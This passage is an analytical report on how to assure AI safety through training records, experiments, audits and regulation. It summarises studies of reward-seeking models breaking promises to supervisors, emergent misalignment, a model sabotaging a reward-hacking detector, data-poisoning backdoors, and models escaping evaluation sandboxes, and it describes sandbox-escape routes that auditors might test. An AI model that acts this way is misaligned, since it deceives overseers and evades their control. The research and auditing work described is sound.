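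Regulators of nuclear protection systems set the first factor, the chance of imperfection, to 1 and use testing to show that the second, the failure rate, is below 1 in 1,000. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes about 3,000 clean tests. If they accepted that development work had brought the chance of imperfection below 1 in 10, they would only need to show a failure rate below 1 in 100, which takes about 300 tests. A credible development record would then replace about 2,700 tests. Rushby admits that this version of the argument is simplified. In particular, a full treatment has to justify judging the two factors separately.

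Aviation regulators give no credit for the possibility that imperfect software will run without failing, so the chance of imperfection has to be as low as one in a billion. Rushby doubts that the DO-178B software standard achieves this. Known incidents suggest that recent aircraft software may fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often. If system testing already accounts for a factor of 1,000, the standard reduces the chance of imperfection to only about 1 in 10,000. The development record would still be useful evidence, but 100,000 times weaker than the official argument requires.

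### Thin evidence and a good safety record

The software safety researcher John McDermid asked in 2001 whether anyone could show that risk falls as the assurance level rises, and questioned the assumptions behind the standards. In 2007, the National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* found very little data on the question. One study compared software certified to Levels A and B and found no discernible difference in the number of remaining anomalies, many of them serious and related to safety. The main extra demand at Level A is MC/DC coverage. In a survey the report cites, 59% of respondents said MC/DC testing rarely revealed errors, and 12% said it never did.

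The study did not find fewer anomalies in Level A software than in Level B. This weakens a possible defense of MC/DC suggested by Rushby's account, that it forces engineers to write detailed requirements before any test runs. That benefit should also have left Level A software with fewer anomalies.

Microsoft spent many millions of dollars and about three years having Windows 2000 evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international security evaluation scheme that relies heavily on documentation. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities before undergoing any such evaluation. Microsoft attributed the improvement to fewer coding errors, a type of flaw that the evaluators did not look closely enough to find.

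A National Research Council report concluded that the link between a good process and good software is too weak to serve as evidence of dependability. Inspecting some of a factory's thousands of identical parts reveals the quality of the rest, but software teams rarely build the same thing twice. The report called claims of extraordinary dependability based on process alone "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible".

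Defenders of DO-178C can reply that the standard explicitly warns against deriving a failure rate from a software level. They can also point to aviation's record. Daniels and Tudor report that, with 27,012 commercial jets in service and nearly 30 years of experience, no passenger airplane has been lost because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements.

A development record can show that software meets its requirements even when those requirements are unsafe. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software did what its requirements specified, but they allowed it to push the nose down after a sensor failed. A complete record tracing every requirement to code and tests would have been accurate but would not have revealed the fault.

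The record also lacks a comparison group, since the standard applies to civilian aircraft worldwide. The National Academies thought a culture of caution and attention to detail probably explained much of the success, and that the standard might help mainly by encouraging that culture. Rushby adds that the industry changes slowly, that its few suppliers have long experience, and that Boeing and Airbus have traditionally watched them closely. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, finds the record comforting but worries that engineers who do not know why the standard works might drop the part that matters. He proposes verifying existing open-source software to each of the standard's levels and counting the defects found for the effort spent.

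In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly suggest a more modest role for records. They distinguish direct evidence that software meets a safety goal from backing evidence that the direct evidence is sound. An assessor normally needs both. For example, an analysis of a program's longest running time is direct evidence that the program responds in time, and a record showing that engineers analyzed the version they shipped is backing evidence.

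### Where tracing breaks down

A language model developer can link a policy against helping with nerve agents to the examples that teach refusal and to the tests that check it. But the developer cannot trace the policy to particular weights in the model, because training adjusts billions of weights together, and the ones involved in a refusal also help the model write poems and tax advice.

Developers also lose the check for code that doesn't trace to any requirement. A reviewer who finds an unexplained branch in an autopilot's code can have it removed, but nobody can list the unintended behaviors a model has learned.

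Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide safety engineering into eight steps. They report that accidents of modern aircraft have come from requirements that did not deal with every hazard, and none from a failure of verification, the step of showing that the implementation meets its specification. AI developers have trouble with both requirements and verification, since nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model or fully explain how a trained one works. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a simpler component, which engineers can verify by ordinary means, to check the model's behavior as it runs.

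An assessor needs experiments to connect development records to a model's behavior. If researchers change one part of training, keep the rest the same and see the model behave differently, then a record of that part becomes evidence about the behavior.

### Which stage of training matters

Developers pretrain a language model to predict text, train it on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then apply reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* tests how much reinforcement learning affects safety. The researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only Gemini's SFT, and compared them with the finished models.

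The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task in which the model could cheat a timing script. The researchers also used another model to look for unwanted behaviors in responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The partly trained models behaved very much like the finished ones. For Gemini, an assessor with limited time should therefore start with the records of pretraining and fine-tuning.

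The post's title claims more than the experiment can show. As a reader pointed out, the researchers did not report results for models with only pretraining, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining. Another reader suggested that Google's safety training by reinforcement learning may be ineffective, in which case the result would be weak evidence about other developers' models. Google DeepMind warns against applying the finding to other model families and expects it could change in future versions of Gemini.

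Reinforcement learning can also change a model in a way that ordinary tests do not detect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that follows its developer's intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, researchers have to make what the grader rewards conflict with what the developer wants.

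To test whether a model follows its grader or OpenAI's leadership when their preferences conflict, researchers fine-tuned two copies of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. They could not just describe the conflict in a prompt, because the model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. The first copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The second copy's documents claimed the reverse. If the first copy uses double quotation marks far more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference. The documents described only what each party preferred, so the model could not learn its response by imitation.

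They first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It usually identified whom each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and even an invented European law. The changes were much smaller in conflicts that did not involve the grader. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had just absorbed the documents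 better, since that should have widened the gaps in all the conflicts.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
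| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that honesty was being graded, so an evaluator who tested both checkpoints under that condition would have preferred it. Knowing how much reinforcement learning each checkpoint had received would have given the evaluator a reason to distrust that result.

The evidence has limits. It comes from one run without safety training, so it does not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the rise was small and uncertain. The documents also made the early checkpoint more honest whichever belief they taught, so they changed more than its beliefs about the grader. The size of the effect depends on the model. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests widened its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points, but the shift in Kimi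 K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, widened only from 2 to 15.

Google DeepMind's result and this one can both be true, because Google DeepMind used ordinary tests, which may not reveal reward-seeking. The models and training also differed, so neither result proves what the other developer would find.

### Effects that an ordinary record would miss

In other experiments, later behavior depended on a detail that a developer might easily leave out of a record. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did.

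The comparison group is more important for an assessor. When the requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class, training on it produced almost no harmful answers elsewhere. A record listing "6,000 examples of insecure code" would not distinguish this model from the one trained without that explanation. In another version, the insecure code appeared only when the request contained a particular trigger. That model seemed almost entirely harmless without the trigger and gave harmful answers about half the time with it.

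Anthropic found a similar effect in November 2025 using its own training tasks. It taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time. Later safety training on chat-like conversations made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. A record of that safety training and a clean set of chat tests would therefore have wrongly reassured an assessor.

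Anthropic then changed one instruction in the training prompt, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its misalignment on other tasks fell by 75–90%. A plausible explanation is that cheating no longer counted as misbehavior, so learning to cheat did not teach the model to misbehave more generally. Records of the two runs could show the same reward, tasks and amount of cheating. Højmark and colleagues add that other research found unwanted generalization even with such an instruction.

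Someone can read all of a model's training data and still miss how it will change the model's behavior. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterward. They repeated this with a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The copy trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of questions.

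The effect mostly disappeared when the two models started from different weights. An assessor could therefore learn more from the origins of the model that generated the data than from the data itself. This matters in practice because many developers now train on text that other models wrote.

The volume of training data can also hide the cause of a behavior. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) tested how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a trigger. Their documents taught models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 were enough for every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. If the documents in the full training set averaged 1,000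 tokens, there were about 260 million of them. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have had about a 1% chance of seeing one of the 250.

The experiment shows that describing a dataset as "99.99% clean" is little reassurance. However, gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the experiment does not show that so few documents could plant a subtler behavior in a much larger model, or that the behavior would survive later training.

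### What a useful record contains

These experiments suggest a more specific list than the usual summary of data sources and training methods.

| What to record | What an assessor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact data for each stage, with sources and order | Search for a trigger or a bad source that comes to light later |
| Every prompt and instruction used in training | See whether the model learned a bad behavior as permitted or as forbidden |
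| The models that wrote, filtered or graded the data, and their ancestry | Judge whether an unwanted trait could have passed from one to another |
| The grader's code and samples of exactly what it received | Find rewards that nobody intended, such as the accidental penalty in Google's Gemini 4 Argon incident |
| How often the model cheated, when, and what the developer changed | Estimate how much reward hacking the training reinforced |
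| Checkpoints from every stage, with their test results | Find the stage at which a behavior appeared |
| Abandoned runs and rejected versions | See how many attempts came before the model that passed |

Developers have little incentive to keep records of models that failed safety tests. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test. If a developer trains ten such models with independent results, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that at least one passes and can be released. The test report for that model would be accurate, but the pass would be much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. A pass means more if the developer fixed the cause of earlier failures than if it only repeated the training with a new random seed.

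Checkpoints let outsiders investigate questions that nobody thought of during training. The study of o3 could apply a method from 2026 to a model that OpenAI had trained much earlier because the checkpoints still existed. A written summary could not have supplied the answer, because nobody had measured reward-seeking that way at the time.

A long development record can still be weak evidence of how a model will behave. An entry reveals little about the model's later behavior if no experiment has linked that kind of entry to behavior in a similar model, though it may still be useful as supporting evidence.

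### How far anyone can verify a record

A developer can make a record hard to alter by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file when it is created. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, and it reveals nothing useful about the contents. Publishing the hashes prevents the developer from quietly rewriting the history after an accident, but it does not show that the files were complete or that the developer used them to train the model.

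In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud (2023) proposed a way to check that last point, called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives a verifier the data in order, the training code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier picks some segments of the training, reruns each one from the checkpoint before it and compares the result with the next checkpoint. A match is strong evidence that the recorded data and code produced the change between the two checkpoints.

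Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so "Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" adds a test that takes less. A model temporarily memorizes part of what it has just seen, so it predicts recent data unusually well, then less well as training continues. The verifier can run each checkpoint on the data that the developer claims to have used just before it. If the usual improvement is missing, the developer may not have trained on that data. The developer also has to commit to its random choices in advance, which makes it harder to pick a starting point that favors a hidden result. In experiments with fairly small language models, the combined checks caught a wide range of forged records, including all the attacks known from earlier work.

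Spot checks catch large deceptions more reliably than small ones. If a developer has falsified 10% of the segments, repeating 29 random ones gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. If it has falsified one segment in 1,000, the same 29 checks give about a 3% chance. Repeated runs also differ slightly because of how the hardware does arithmetic, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches, which might conceal a small amount of undisclosed data. Souly's experiment shows that a small amount may be all an attacker needs.

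Reinforcement learning makes verification even harder. The model generates its own training data as it learns, and the rewards may come from another model, a live program or a person. To repeat a segment of training, the verifier needs the saved attempts and rewards. To check that the rewards were genuine, the verifier also needs the graders and environments as they were during that segment. This requires much more access than outside auditors usually get.

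A verified record can also accurately describe a bad process, since verification confirms what a model was trained on but not what it learned. If the recorded dataset included the 250 poisoned documents, every check would pass, because the developer did train on them. The same is true of the number sequences from the misaligned model.

An assessor can partly close that gap by combining the two kinds of work. After the developer hands over its records, the assessor picks a stage, has someone repeat it from the saved checkpoint, and runs the same behavioral tests on the repeated version and the original. If the two behave alike, the record probably contains what mattered at that stage. If they don't, either something is missing from the record or the behavior depends on chance. If it depends on chance, a safety result from a single training run deserves less trust.

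## Auditing a developer's safety practices

Developers give very few outsiders all the checkpoints, graders and staff help needed to repeat a stage of training, and those who get them are usually auditors. An auditor examines a developer's practices or systems against stated criteria and must not have worked on them. Much of what auditors examine, such as who can stop a release or how quickly the company reacts to an alarm, doesn't appear in training records.

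An auditor can check that a safeguard exists or that it works. Accounting firms sell these checks as separate products under SOC 2, a scheme for examining technology companies' security. A Type 1 report covers whether controls are suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

A single control can show the difference between process-based and outcome-based assurance. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. Suppose a developer responds by requiring every evaluation to run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access.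 Any attempt to get out triggers an alert, and an on-call engineer must stop the run within 15 minutes.

### Criteria, scope and access

The auditor and the developer first agree on what counts as a pass. To check that a sandbox policy exists, they might require the head of security's approval of it. To check that the policy works, they might require that no evaluation in the past six months reached an unapproved address, and that engineers stopped at least 95% of flagged runs in time. Almost any developer can meet the first criterion, including one whose sandbox leaks, so meeting it is very weak evidence that the sandbox works (a likelihood ratio close to one).

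The White House accord, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, calls for outsiders to assess whether controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). That wording favors checking that controls work, but only against what the developer intended. A sandbox that leaks through software downloads would pass if the developer meant only to block direct connections.

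For many of the most serious risks, nobody has written criteria that an auditor could apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies seldom make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Her objection is weaker for claims about a sandbox than for claims that a model is aligned.

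Even when a threshold is written down, a developer and a reviewer can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. But METR thinks those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

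Next, the auditor and the developer agree on scope and access. An auditor checking that the sandbox policy exists needs the document and perhaps an hour with the person who wrote it. Checking that the policy works requires a list of all evaluation runs, the network logs, permission to run programs inside the sandbox, and time with the engineers on call. The scope also has to include every team that runs evaluations, because the product team may test models outside the safety team's sandbox.

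METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much reviewers' access can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier report, also drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR also interviewed key employees. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they are unlikely to discover facts its writers left out or didn't know.

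Reviewers who get access to a developer's confidential information must also keep it secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer, but it leaves fewer colleagues who can check the reviewers' work.

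### Records, interviews and tests

An auditor can check that the sandbox exists by asking for an example of a sandboxed run, but the developer will pick a good one. To find out whether the sandbox works, the auditor should choose the runs, after first checking that the list of runs is complete. Suppose the developer lists 4,000 evaluation runs, but the auditor estimates 4,300 from the bills for its computing cluster. The auditor should investigate the 300 missing runs before drawing a sample, because a team that skips the sandbox may well also fail to list its runs.

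If the auditor picks 60 of the 4,000 runs at random and finds that all 60 ran in the sandbox, the 3/*n* rule puts the share that ran outside it at no more than 5%, or 200 runs. A random sample can also miss the riskiest cases. If 20 runs had special permission to use the internet, a sample of 60 has about a 26% chance of including any of them. The auditor should examine all 20 separately.

Interviews work best when they are about specific events. Most engineers will say yes if an auditor asks whether they follow the sandbox policy, so it is more useful to ask when they last needed internet access during an evaluation and how they got it. If three engineers separately describe the same workaround, the auditor has learned something they could not have found in the policy document, and can then look for that workaround in the logs.

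Logs contain only what the developer's instruments recorded, so the auditor should also test the control directly. For example, the auditor can run a harmless program inside the sandbox that tries to contact a server the auditor controls. The program could try a direct connection, then the internal mirror from which evaluations download software, then a tool that has its own web access. The auditor should tell one senior manager about the test in advance, so that nobody mistakes it for an attack, but should not tell the engineers on call. Running the test at 3 a.m. on a Sunday will also show whether anyone responds to the alert.

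Suppose an auditor's test program can't connect directly out of the sandbox but gets out through the software mirror without triggering an alert. The developer would have passed a check of its policy, and might have passed a review of past alerts, since this leak triggers none. But even if the test had found no leak, it would have covered only the routes the auditor tried, and a capable model may find others.

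### Reporting and following up

One sentence is enough to report whether the control exists, but a report on whether it works should give the number of runs sampled, the routes tried, the failures, the teams left out of scope and anything the developer removed before publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely. It also had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they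 have to trust METR's judgment of that evidence.

A veto over publication is more damaging than redaction because a reader may never learn that a review took place. Hiding unfavorable reviews makes the published ones weaker evidence, just as discarding models that fail a safety test makes a pass weaker evidence. Suppose a reviewer gives a favorable verdict to 80% of sound developers and 20% of unsound ones, so that a favorable verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4. If a developer commissions five independent reviews and publishes only the favorable ones, even an unsound developer has a 67% chance of getting at least one, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. A public list of every review that a developer starts, including those it abandons, would prevent developers from hiding reviews in this way.

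Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it requested no redactions and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies in a pilot had a "silent exit option". METR says this is because its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

At follow-up, as in the earlier steps, the auditor can either accept a record from the developer or test directly. A ticket marked "closed" shows that someone declared the leak fixed. To test the fix, the auditor can run the program again through the same mirror and some new routes. The auditor should also ask why nobody had noticed the leak, since whatever hid it may be hiding others.

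### Current arrangements

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. It has four layers. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same things. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers. The accord is voluntary and, as Mascellino notes, creates no new regulatory requirements.

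The original text had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force. By then SpaceX had replaced xAI on the list of companies. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last column below gives the minimum evidence that could show a company had met each commitment.

| Deadline | Commitment | Minimum evidence |
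|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A list of names |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A published document |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | A written standard |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Minutes |

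The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the December documents should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and controls that stop models from getting into technical systems in unexpected ways. A company could meet every deadline without anyone having tested a control. That is reasonable for a first step, since auditors need something to audit, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An audit that required six months of evidence about controls that started on January 31 could not be completed before the end of July 2027.

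Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September that such evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of both finished models and training processes.

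OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the finding concerns a model that OpenAI is about to release.

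California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, relies on disclosure instead of audits. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full versions for five years. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required an annual independent audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

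*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The law has inspired similar legal frameworks in New York and Illinois. Under SB 53, a developer may not make materially false statements about whether it follows its published framework, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives the framework some weight as evidence, provided that someone can catch a false statement.

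New York City has required audits since 2023 for a much narrower kind of system. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and must post a summary. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites the law as an example of an audit rule too narrow to change what employers do.

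| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Practices, meaning the controls on models | The other three layers report to a board committee, and none of the four requires publication |
| METR at Anthropic | Both practices and models | METR publishes, and Anthropic can require some redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Depends on each assessor's agreed scope | The assessors publish, and OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
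| California's SB 53 | Mostly practices, through the developer's own documents, with some information about each new model | The developer publishes and can redact |
| New York City's hiring law | The tool's results | The employer posts a summary |

### What ratings of safety frameworks measured

People without special access can still assess the documents that developers publish. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies gave a number for how much risk they would tolerate or said which capabilities would make them pause development.

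The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in the summer of 2025 on a range of evidence, including a survey of the companies. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI came second with a C. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI systems at least as capable as people.

A low score is fairly good evidence that a company's safety framework is weak. If the company has not written down when it would pause, outsiders cannot hold it to a limit, whatever its executives privately intend. A high score is much weaker evidence of what the company does, because the raters could see a promise to isolate models during testing but could not check the network logs. A developer with a well-drafted policy and poor isolation could score higher than one with sound isolation and a two-page policy.

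The public record can't show whether better-rated companies have fewer incidents, because companies that look harder for incidents and publish what they find will appear to have more of them. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest grades from the Future of Life Institute, and both later disclosed that models had got out of their test environments.

### What happened when auditors no longer depended on their clients

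The best causal evidence that audit design matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported them to the regulator. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, about half of which kept the existing system.

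For the rest, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterward. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. The false readings tended to cluster just below the limit. Out of every 100 plants, 93 got a clean report, although only 41 were within the limit. Even if the auditors never failed a compliant plant, they must have passed 52 of the 59 that broke the limit. A clean report would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and would raise an assessor's belief that the plant was within the limit from 41% to only 44%.

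Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Among the same 100 plants, that would cut false passes from 52 to about 10. A clean report would then have a likelihood ratio of almost 6 and raise the belief that a plant complied from 41% to about 80%, even though the document would look the same.

When the researchers measured pollution at the end of the experiment, plants under the reformed system had also cut it by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. This is unusually strong evidence for an audit, since it shows an effect on the outcome the audit was meant to improve. But the experiment can't separate the effects of the individual changes, because most plants in the reformed group got all of them.

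More auditing under the old incentives might have achieved much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports an experiment in which the same four economists worked with Gujarat's regulator to increase inspections at a random set of plants. Those plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the limits. But the regulator found no additional extreme polluters, and average emissions did not fall significantly, so judging the program by its inspection count would have been misleading.

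Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI would be difficult. An engineer can measure smoke from a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, and a second engineer can repeat the measurement. An assessor of a frontier developer has no such limit for most risks and needs the developer's help to measure almost anything. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while the White House accord covers six companies and few organizations can assess them. Randomly assigning one of three or four qualified assessors to each company would not achieve much.

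It is more practical for companies to pay into a common fund that hires the assessors, and for a second team to repeat a random sample of the first team's tests. In the sandbox example, the second team would need only a list of the routes the first team tried, an afternoon's access and the authority to visit without notice.

### Who should do the auditing

The accord does not specify who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might accept a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent review of auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation, in which an outside body checks an auditor's competence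 and impartiality.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favored accredited firms. The argument about undefined independence is still correct. But accreditation would still let clients choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. In accounting, conflict-of-interest rules, legal liability and outside inspection of firms' work limit the damage, but AI assessors have little of that yet.

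Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in how tests of frontier models can go wrong, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR meets at least part of this description. It runs on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, although AI companies also give it model access and computing credits for its research.

An evaluator can depend on a company in ways that are not financial. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the rules for accountants applied. In Gyges's view, METR also has too few staff,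 and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors get their authority from the law.

The objection about authority is harder to answer than the one about friendships. METR could address friendships by moving offices or reassigning staff, but a nonprofit cannot give itself a legal right of entry. An assessor who expects to lose access after an unwelcome report has some of the same incentives as a Gujarat auditor who expected to lose a client. Even without a law, a public contract that fixed how long the arrangement lasts and the grounds for ending it would help.

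The friendships exist partly because few people understand these systems. One writer of the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Barring everyone with such ties would make assessors easier to trust but less able to tell when they are being fooled. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face has an interest too, since Anthropic is talking to it about becoming an evaluator.

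One alternative is a single body for the whole industry. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for US brokers under government supervision. Such a body could assign and pay assessors centrally, as in Gujarat, but it could also end up serving the companies that fund it. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) covers other proposals, which come from state and federal legislation and from executive action.

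An assessor can judge the independence of any of these auditors partly by what it has published against a client's wishes. METR's view that Anthropic may have crossed its early warning threshold is some evidence against Gyges's unqualified "no", because a captured reviewer would have had good reason to leave it out. But METR also agreed that the risk was low, so the disagreement did Anthropic little harm. A finding that delayed the release of an important model would be much stronger evidence of independence.

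## Certifying the management system

A hospital that buys AI tools from thirty suppliers cannot send auditors to all of them. It can instead rely on certification, in which a competent third party states in writing that a product or organization meets a published standard.

The best-known certificate for AI developers is based on ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023.

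### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

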